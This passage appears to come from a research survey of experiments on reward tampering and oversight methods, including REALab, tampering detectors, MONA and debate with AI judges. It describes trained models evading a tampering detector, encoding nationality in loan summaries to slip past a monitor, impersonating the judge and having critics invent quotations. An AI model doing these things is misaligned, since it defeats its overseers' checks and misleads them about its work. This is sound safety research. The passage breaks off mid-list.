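Uesato and colleagues used REALab to test decoupled approval, in which each rating concerns an action drawn separately from the one the agent carries out. In their main task, Unlock Door, a large room contains small apples worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. They counted an episode as tampering if the gap between written and observed feedback ever exceeded 10.

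| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard training on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. This raised its observed returns to a scale roughly 300 times larger than those of an agent with secure rewards.

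Both approval agents maximised only their next rating, so they had no reason to walk towards a distant block. The agent without decoupling gathered apples as intended until it happened to pass a block. It then threw the block, which raised its next rating, and went back to gathering apples.

The drop from 78% to 18% is only partly due to looking one step ahead, because the approval agents also got much more informative feedback. Their judge was a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, and it rated each action by how much the action would help in the long run. The standard agent had to learn the long-run value of its actions from the apples it collected.

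The comparison between 18% and 6% is cleaner, because those two agents used the same judge and learning algorithm and differed only in which action the judge rated. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of the agent with secure rewards, whose 6% was presumably accidental because it gained nothing by moving blocks. The returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are too close to favour either method, since returns varied by up to a point between training runs.

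Each figure averages only two training runs, although Uesato and colleagues evaluated the trained agents over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard agents, whose rates varied by 20 points across three runs. The two approval agents in the table use policy gradients, whereas the standard and secure-reward agents use a form of Q-learning. When the approval agents also used Q-learning, the tampering rate was 26% without decoupling and 12% with it. Without the correction for rare queries described earlier, the rate with decoupling was 19%.

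Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions, in which the possible corruption was much larger than the rewards. Decoupled approval earned at least 80% of the judge's return in every world, while approval without decoupling did so in 35% of them.

### What the blocks leave out

Decoupling gave no advantage on a second REALab task, Seek-Avoid. Agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, and both kinds of approval agent tampered in 1% of episodes. This time, Uesato and colleagues had trained the judge to penalize tampering, using the simulator's record of when it happened. With a judge that ignored tampering, agents on this task tampered often, and so did the judge's network when it played the game. That fits the theory, because decoupling can't correct a judge that doesn't penalize tampering.

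The blocks also allow only simple kinds of tampering. Moving a block shifts the ratings of every action by roughly the same amount, which is close to the condition that the proof for decoupled approval requires. The blocks can't represent a permanent change that raises ratings only for particular actions, and decoupling offers less protection against that kind of tampering.

Tampering was also separate from the work. An agent could solve every task without noticing the blocks, and when the blocks were too far from the apples, agents never discovered that moving them increased their reward, so the experimenters had to adjust the distance. An assistant that talks to its judge all day has no such separation, since the skills it needs for the work are largely the skills it would need to influence the judge. *REALab* therefore calls the platform a "valid but incomplete unit test", meaning that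 failure there is a serious warning but success doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

The judge was a simulation that could give accurate ratings indefinitely. Training took around 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. The results support the claim that decoupling removes an incentive to tamper when good ratings are available, but they do not show whether people can supply such ratings.

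### Training against a tampering detector

A more obvious defence is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on labelled episodes with and without tampering, then reduced the agent's reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering. The episode ended as soon as that estimate rose above 50%.

In an earlier test on a standard agent it had not seen before, the detector flagged every episode that contained tampering. When it was added to the agent with secure rewards, tampering fell from 6% to 2%. The detector ended no episodes early, so false alarms weren't a problem.

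An agent trained against the detector, with its rewards stored in the blocks, still tampered in 84% of episodes, with an average true return of 1.2. The ordinary agent had simply moved one block into place. The new agent spun between the two blocks and nudged each a little at a time, which the detector had not learned to recognise. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector. The detector had passed every test beforehand, but it failed to make tampering less common. It probably didn't make tampering more common either, since the difference between 84% and 78% is well within the variation between runs.

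Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector alongside decoupling, so that any tampering the detector misses brings no extra reward. Another option is to keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to deploy the finished system. The agent then cannot learn what kinds of tampering the detector misses, provided that developers don't keep retraining until a system passes.

### Detecting tampered measurements

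A detector might be harder to fool if it used the model's own representation of the situation, as the reporter in the diamond example was meant to do. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets to test this idea on language models.

One dataset consists of short Python programs based on the diamond story. A vault object starts with a diamond inside, and code for a "protector" and a "robber" then alters the vault. Three checks measure the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one program, the protector's code rigs the shine and description checks, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, so all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone.

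The developers have a small trusted set of programs, on which the checks are always right, and a larger untrusted set, on which all the checks sometimes pass for a false reason. They train a model to predict the checks, then have to turn it into a detector that separates real successes from fake ones, without knowing which untrusted successes are real. The detector's score is the probability that it rates a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing would score 50%.

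One of the better techniques used fakes that passed only some of the checks. When some checks pass and others fail, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate these inconsistent cases from trusted ones. They hoped it would also detect fakes that passed every check.

The results depended heavily on the dataset:

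- On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. The paper's text and its summary table disagree about how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers.
- On stories about an AI that either earns a profit or deceives its auditors, for example with a counterfeit bank website, the probe for inconsistent evidence did best but was far from perfect.
- On an artificial task about edits to a text, that probe clearly beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling.
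- On programs that pass their tests but are wrong, which is the most realistic of the four, the new techniques did no better than simple baselines.

The researchers or their scripts made the fakes in advance, and no model learned to produce them for reward. The benchmarks therefore measure detection before any model has learned to evade it, and the REALab detector also looked good at that stage. The models were small even for 2023, with at most 7 billion parameters. Later work has moved to behaviour that models produce themselves, as in the 2026 experiments on introspective oversight described earlier.

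### MONA

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the reward for tampering without having to detect the tampering. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, targets multi-step reward hacking, where an early action sets up a high score that a later action collects. Both actions must be necessary for the high score.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns to choose the action a_i in situation s_i that maximises

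r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ r(s_(i+1), a_(i+1)) + γ² r(s_(i+2), a_(i+2)) + …]

Here r is the reward, E is an average over what might happen next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the judge's opinion:

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

The immediate reward r_I is what the action earns at once. The approval r_A is the judge's estimate of how much the action will help later. If an action makes a later reward easier to win by corrupt means, ordinary training credits the action with that reward, while MONA credits it only if the judge thinks it was a good idea.

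This rule is almost the same as approval without decoupling in REALab. The new contributions are testing it on language models and working out what the judge may look at.

### Writing easy tests

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The reward for the program was the share of these tests it passed. The model could therefore do well by writing ten correct but trivial tests. For a problem about counting items in a list, it could keep testing the empty list and then write a program that always returned zero.

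Suppose that easy tests earn 0.09 and thorough ones 0.10, and that the program then scores 1.0 on easy tests and 0.7 on thorough ones. Ordinary training (with γ = 1) compares totals of 1.09 and 0.80, so it favours easy tests. MONA compares only 0.09 with 0.10 when it trains the test-writing step, so it favours thorough ones. (These scores are illustrative, but the experiment did give the tests a tenth of the program's weight.)

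Both methods received the same rewards. Over ten runs of each, ordinary training reached a higher observed score than MONA, but its programs did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back, where MONA's programs did better. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training would have something to improve. The experiment therefore demonstrates the incentive more than it estimates how often the incentive matters in practice.

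Filan raised a good objection to this result in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with a co-author of the MONA paper. If the rating depended only on correctness, easy tests would score as well as thorough ones, and MONA would not favour either. Lindner replied that the rater probably also scored thorough tests slightly higher, despite its instructions, and that the team had never run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He argued that people would have the same mild preference, because ten copies of one test look odd. That seems plausible for this task. It also means that MONA removes the incentive to set up a hack but relies on the judge, or on the model's existing habits, to favour something better.

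### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

In another experiment, the same kind of model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

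Ordinary training exceeded that limit, while MONA roughly reached it. The monitor's average penalties for both were below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, its summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 was fairly neutral about her finances. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary emphasized how little money she had left and described this as needing careful consideration. Swapping nationalities across the whole dataset sharply reduced the ordinary model's score and left MONA's unchanged, which confirms that nationality was driving the ordinary model's decisions.

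The summary and the decision each look normal on their own, so a monitor that inspects them separately will find little wrong. MONA worked here because the model gets no reward for a slanted summary when it writes one.

### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues used a simple gridworld to vary how far ahead an agent looked. On a four-by-four grid, the agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for every other step. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for 2 points.

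Approval was based on the calculated prospects of a policy that did the task as intended. With this approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera. Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent solve the task less reliably. Looking a few steps further ahead made up for this, and there was still a range of lookahead distances at which the agent succeeded without hacking. That range was wider when the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, because the hack took longer to set up.

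Training with MONA also instilled the intended behaviour in an agent that started with a policy of always blocking the camera. MONA therefore does more than make an agent less likely to discover the trick.

### Performance costs and one-step hacks

MONA reinforces only actions whose value the judge can see, so training with it misses good strategies that the judge doesn't understand. The paper's example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first took it for a blunder, so training on their approval would have discouraged it. Ordinary training was the better choice for Go because winning is exactly defined. MONA makes more sense when the final score is unreliable and a hidden failure would be serious. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring for them.

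In theory, the loss in performance is limited. If the approval for each action equals the result an expert would achieve by continuing from there, MONA does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it picks the best next action by the expert's standards, whereas imitation would copy the expert's usual choice.

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, though a penalty on program length limited this. A chatbot can also tell users what they want to hear in a single answer. REALab gives a rough idea of how much tampering can remain. Its agent trained on approval without decoupling still tampered in 18% of episodes, because throwing a nearby block had an immediate benefit.

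Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are easier to notice, and that designers should make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. This advice may be hard to follow with very capable systems, which could do a lot within a short step. Designers can also count real rewards for a few steps before switching to approval, but the effect is hard to predict. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looked one step ahead earned 91 points and one that looked two steps ahead earned −91.

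An AI can also exploit the judge's foresight. In the interview, Filan described an argument that Richard Ngo made in 2020. Suppose an AI is writing a book and the judge approves the opening paragraph after imagining how the rest will go. If the judge imagines propaganda and mistakenly likes it, one-step training will reward the paragraph that starts the propaganda. The MONA paper accepts that a policy still has an incentive to make the judge expect good results, though it no longer has an incentive to corrupt later ratings.

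### Approval that depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues warn that basing approval on an action's results brings back the incentive that MONA removes, even though a judge who sees those results can usually rate the action better. In the objectives above, if r_A accurately forecasts the rewards to come, it equals the part of the ordinary objective that MONA had dropped, and the two methods become identical. In the programming example, a judge who correctly predicted the program's score would add 1.0 for easy tests and 0.7 for thorough ones, so easy tests would again receive more reward.

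An accurate forecast is harmful here because it predicts a flawed score. An accurate forecast of the true outcome would be ideal, but it would make MONA unnecessary.

The researchers tested this on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model, which training didn't change, read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The model being trained couldn't coordinate with its later self, but it still learned to slant the summary according to nationality, and the frozen copy responded to the slant. As before, swapping nationalities changed the decisions.

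Their paper ranks six ways of building approval, from safest to least safe:

| How the judge arrives at approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the judge would finish the task after this action | Rules out plans the judge couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on | Rules out plans the judge can't understand |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack and count it as success |
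| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the score | The AI can nudge the judge into completing a hack |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the AI finish the task for real | Is the same as ordinary training |

The main language-model experiments used the approach in the second row, which the authors expect to be right in many cases. The prediction market shows how an honest judge can go wrong. Traders might notice that a loan summary hints at nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and bid up the price. The judge would then approve the summary without knowing why. For the same reason, the authors are wary of hindsight feedback, in which the judge sees later consequences, even though it can help with one-step hacks such as flattery.

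### A reproduction with learned approval

Approval in the gridworld came from a perfect policy, which no real project has. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repackaged the published code and replaced that approval with weaker versions. Some added noise or deliberate errors, and others used classifiers trained on past episodes, with approval set to the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of hacking.

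Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data the MONA team had released, without repeating the full training runs. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, it never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

The best run with a learned judge also never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Its average return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 an agent would get by wandering until the 50-step limit. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to block the camera.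 Heath did not test approval based on simulated or achieved outcomes, the cases where Farquhar and colleagues expect hacking to return.

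## Experiments that train language models by debate before an AI judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most early experiments with language models only tested whether a debate helped a judge choose the right answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate two-choice questions about long passages, assigning each debater a side that was wrong half the time. The judge became more accurate. But the debaters argued for whichever answer they were assigned, so this design can't show whether debate improves a model's own answers. In the main experiments of 2026, the model writes its own answer and a critic then attacks it.

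### Mathematics with hidden answers

Experimenters can tell persuasion from correctness by using mathematics problems with a single final answer, because a program can check each solution against an answer the judge never sees. If the judge's scores rise while the share of right answers falls, the policy is learning to persuade.

Kenton and colleagues used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and kept half for validation. Their policy was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, as a new model might pass the older one that supervises it.

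In the debate version, one model acts as both solver and critic. The solver writes a solution, and the critic reads it and argues against it. Both can reason in private before writing. The judge reads both texts, then votes on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward is the share r of favourable votes, as in training without a critic, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. Each run limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for longer ones.

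After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic only needs to help the solver learn to write correct solutions. In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues therefore don't require the critic to be honest. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues the case as strongly as possible whatever the facts.

### Training without a critic

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked early and then fell. The solver's most common way of raising its scores was to add comments to its solutions that gave a verdict in the voice of the judge, or of an imaginary critic who had found no errors. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

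One late solution concerns a boss who adds nine letters, in order, to a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary always types the top letter and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver counted the combinations of the first seven letters that might be left and answered 2⁷ = 128. It assumed that letter 9 always comes next, but the secretary may already have typed it, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The right answer is 704. The solver also wrote that the critic could find no flaws, although this version had no critic. It added that the judge would find the argument easy to follow, and the judge did call the reasoning sound.

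Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If TP and FP are the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the wrong and right answers that it rejects, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

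Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.61. If the solver then learns to make the judge accept all 70 right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones, the average score rises from 0.72 to 0.97 and the coefficient falls to 0.27. (These figures are illustrative.)

Persuasion also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, performance on the validation problems fell more with training on true answers than with training on the judge's votes. They suggest that exploiting one weakness in a judge may work on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy could learn a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it on all the others.

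### Adding a critic

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

In unrounded figures, the critic raised the peak from 72.63% to 74.74%, a gain of 2.11 points. Training on the true answers raised it by 4.67 points, so the critic recovered 45% (2.11/4.67) of the gap.

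That percentage depends heavily on one run. There were three runs without a critic and four with one, but only one with true answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, the percentage would have been 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several solutions to the same problem as independent.

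They also needed the true answers to find each peak. A developer without those answers would not know when to stop training, and without a critic, stopping late substantially lowers accuracy. The stable accuracy therefore matters more in practice than the extra two points.

Some of that stability may come from slower learning. To keep two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if the critic did nothing. The transcripts suggest slower learning isn't the whole explanation, since the solver in late debates still took shortcuts but no longer impersonated the judge.

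### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections were excellent. In one late debate, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression and used the value at the edge of a range. The critic pointed out in under 100 words that an equation that had to have three positive roots had only one real root at that edge, so the value was impossible, and the judge ruled against the solver. Other objections were quibbles about wording, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers.

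Kenton and colleagues report that without a limit on length, critiques grew until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Even with a limit, the critic used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. The team thinks that players trained by debate will hack the judge by default unless designers restrain them.

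The solver can still learn when the critic is unfair, because it learns from the difference between the scores of right and wrong solutions. Suppose harsh critiques leave the judge accepting 40% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. A right solution still scores 0.30 more on average, so training favours it. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts 2% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones, the difference is only 0.01, and chance variation in the judge's votes will obscure it.

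A word limit prevents this, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. The critic may also be unable to convince the judge even when it classifies a solution correctly. In separate runs, Kenton and colleagues held the solver fixed and trained the critic with the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy.

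They also instructed the solver to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, with or without a critic. The judge again stayed more reliable with a critic. The test provides little evidence about models that already deceive habitually, a case the team left to future work.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

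Kenton and colleagues tested debate with a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. A solver trained alone hacked this judge sooner than it hacked the standard one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver rebut the critique helped further. With both, accuracy was almost the same as with the standard judge and a critic alone. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a rebuttal had shown no benefit.

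Under the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver's rebuttals used capital letters and made accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on mathematical detail when it saw a rebuttal than when it saw only the critique, and the first solutions improved.

### Alternatives that failed

Kenton and colleagues tried several other defences. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better, as people do in ordinary RLHF. They hoped that seeing a right solution would make a wrong one less convincing, but the policy hacked this judge faster, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. In another, the solver had to present short, numbered steps to make checking easier. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format distracted it from the mathematics.

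Two variants of debate, one that allowed draws and one with critics that did not learn during training, also did no better than training without a critic. The team concludes that the critic must train alongside the solver, but other experiments cast doubt on this.

### An experiment in which the critic hacked the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026). That team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Training by debate made the model's answers more accurate than training on the judge's opinion alone, but less accurate than training on the true answers. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, all the methods did about equally well. These results come from one run of each method.

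The judge got worse as the solver improved. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to say first that the solution looked right, then denounce it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, has no incentive to be honest, and speaks last. Kenton and colleagues instead point to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and judge solutions to them, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, roughly 600 words. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, which still had a lot to learn about both solving the problems and criticising solutions.

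The rules can't explain the difference between the two experiments, because Kenton and colleagues' main version also gave the critic the last word and rewarded it only for rejections. A more likely reason is the length of the critiques, which could run to 768 tokens in one experiment and 150 words in the other. Kenton and colleagues' own critic overwhelmed the judge when its critiques had no length limit. But their solver's accuracy then collapsed, whereas the Qwen solver kept improving, so length can't fully explain the difference. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites both experiments and still calls the exploitation of judges an open challenge.

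### When a critic helps a weak judge

Training is expensive, so some researchers study the judge's verdicts without training any models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had stronger models answer programming problems and grid puzzles, and weaker models judge the answers. In the baseline, called consultancy, the solver defends its own answer unopposed. In debate, a critic decides whether to agree with the answer, so it can endorse a correct one.

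The table shows the judge's improvement in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Solver and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
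| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, debate lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it.

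*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same team, gives an example of each outcome. One problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The solver's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic gave the correct bound, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program. In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when n = 0. The judge wrongly claimed to have verified that the program handled this case separately, and dismissed the warning.

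Five pairs are too few to make the two conditions more than a plausible hypothesis. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge with a model as large as the solver, the gain shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points, because the better judge needed less help. Simplifying the original judge's instructions cut the gain to 7.3 points, because the original instructions to be sceptical had made the judge reject too many right answers when it had no critic.

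### Selecting answers instead of training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, published a 2026 study that imitates training by generating many answers and selecting those that do best with the judge. In best-of-n selection, a model draws n answers from a pool and keeps the one with the highest score. If the pool has N answers and an answer ranks r-th from the bottom, the chance of selecting it is

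(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that no drawn answer beats it, and the second is the chance that every drawn answer is worse. In a pool of 50, drawing ten answers selects the top one 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. Raising n therefore acts a little like training for longer.

The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per problem. They could then select more strongly among the solutions, the critiques or the rebuttals and see how this affected accuracy. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a smaller Qwen model that answered with a single word. The main experiment covered 28 problems in programming, grid puzzles and Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

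Selecting programs by the judge's opinion alone made them less accurate, much as training did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Adding a critic raised accuracy, but selecting the critiques that most lowered a solution's score made almost no difference, and the researchers could not tell whether it helped or hurt. A follow-up comment reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique added little except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

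This conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a critic that doesn't learn is no better than none. The difference in methods could explain the conflict. The solver trained without a critic discovered a trick on one problem and used it on all the others. Best-of-n selection treats each problem separately, so the solver can't do that. A fixed critic may be good enough until the solver has time to learn its weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment notes this limit of its method and plans to compare it with full training runs.

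The study also shows that a critique can succeed with a faulty argument. A solver proposed a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching tree. One critic failed to find a counterexample, and the judge put the chance that the solver's program was right at 59%. A stronger critic tried a centre with two branches of length one, for which the formula gives 6, and claimed that the true value was 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The judge was right to reject the formula but didn't notice that the critic's value was also wrong. The average is 1 + 4 = 5, because the first step reaches one end and each two-step trip after that has an even chance of reaching the other.

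### Whether extra rounds help

The experiments disagree most about whether the solver should be able to reply to the critic.

| Experiment | Effect of a rebuttal |
|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, training with the standard judge | No advantage |
| Kenton and colleagues, training with the weakened judge | Better verdicts and more accurate solutions |
| Elasky and colleagues, verdicts without training | No measurable change |
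| Arcadia Alignment, selection on code and puzzles | More accurate solutions |
| Arcadia Alignment, selection on Lean proofs | Less accurate solutions |

One possible explanation, for which the evidence is mixed, is that a rebuttal helps judges who can't work things out for themselves. This fits Kenton and colleagues' two judges, and Arcadia Alignment's main judge also wasn't allowed to reason. But when Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason about programming problems, the results hardly changed, and the weakest judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment gained nothing from longer debates.

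Whether the critic was trained may matter more. Elasky and colleagues' critic was an untrained model that could agree with the solver, so it made few false accusations for a rebuttal to correct. A critic trained with reward only for rejections will make many. If so, a rebuttal is mainly useful for correcting the false accusations that training the critic has caused. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion, that a single critique provides nearly all the benefit, to verdicts without training.

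The Lean result doesn't fit either explanation. On those problems, giving the solver more room to think helped more than adding a debate, so the difficulty may have been finding a proof at all. The rebuttal led the judge to accept more solutions, but fewer of them were right.

### Training a prover and an estimator

All these experiments use simple rules under which the critic attacks the whole answer. Guan and Hou instead tested prover-estimator debate, where the estimator must estimate the probability of each of the prover's subclaims. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages, with larger commercial models in place of the human judge.

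The models learned very little. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover hardly changed from the original model and usually earned a negative reward. The larger models showed no clear progress either. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

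Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because incentives that work for ideal players may be impossible to learn by ordinary training. Their evidence doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the models were too small and trained too briefly. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. If a prover barely changes during training, its behaviour doesn't show what its incentives would have led it to do. The estimator also failed to improve, even though it learned directly from labels for the subclaims, which is easier than learning from a single judgement at the end, as the theory requires. This suggests that the task was too hard for it, whatever the rules rewarded. Guan and Hou did not test whether the method resists obfuscated arguments, which it was invented to do.

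### Tasks without checkable answers

Mathematics makes reward hacking visible, but a model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning. In trial debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found a critic that approved a correct answer without examining the unproved claim it rested on. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, they collected olympiad problems from the previous few months. According to their post, the models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. The experiment counts a critic's valid objection to such a step as a mistake.

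This also makes the judge's task harder than it would be in many real uses. A judge that finds a flaw in a solution must still decide whether the final answer happens to be correct, which may mean solving the problem. Kenton and colleagues point out that debate loses some of its theoretical advantage as a result, because checking one step no longer settles the question. Results on mathematics problems may therefore understate how much a critic could help a judge assess a research plan, where one serious flaw can be decisive.

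It may just as easily overstate it. A judge can check algebra for errors, but has less evidence to rely on when assessing essays or policy advice if both sides are persuasive. Even in programming, the answer key can be wrong. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate appeared to make judges accept 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues traced the result to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and an automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

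Kenton and colleagues plan to study tasks with no answer key by using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. This would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not those that fool both. Designers would also lose the accuracy measurements they used to make debate work. The team knew that critiques of unlimited length were ruining the solver because it could see accuracy collapse. A developer could choose a word limit on mathematics problems and then use it elsewhere, but 150 words may be plenty to explain an error in algebra and far too few to explain a flaw in the design of an experiment.

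## Experiments with panels of AI judges and judges that answer first

A policy can learn the weaknesses of a single judge. Using a panel of judges reduces reward hacking, but the judges often make the same mistakes, and training steers the policy towards those mistakes.

### The first reward-model ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and five smaller reward models learned from the labels. The policy was optimised against the small models' scores, while the large model measured true quality. The team compared three ways of combining the five scores:

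- the mean
- the worst case, which is the lowest of the five
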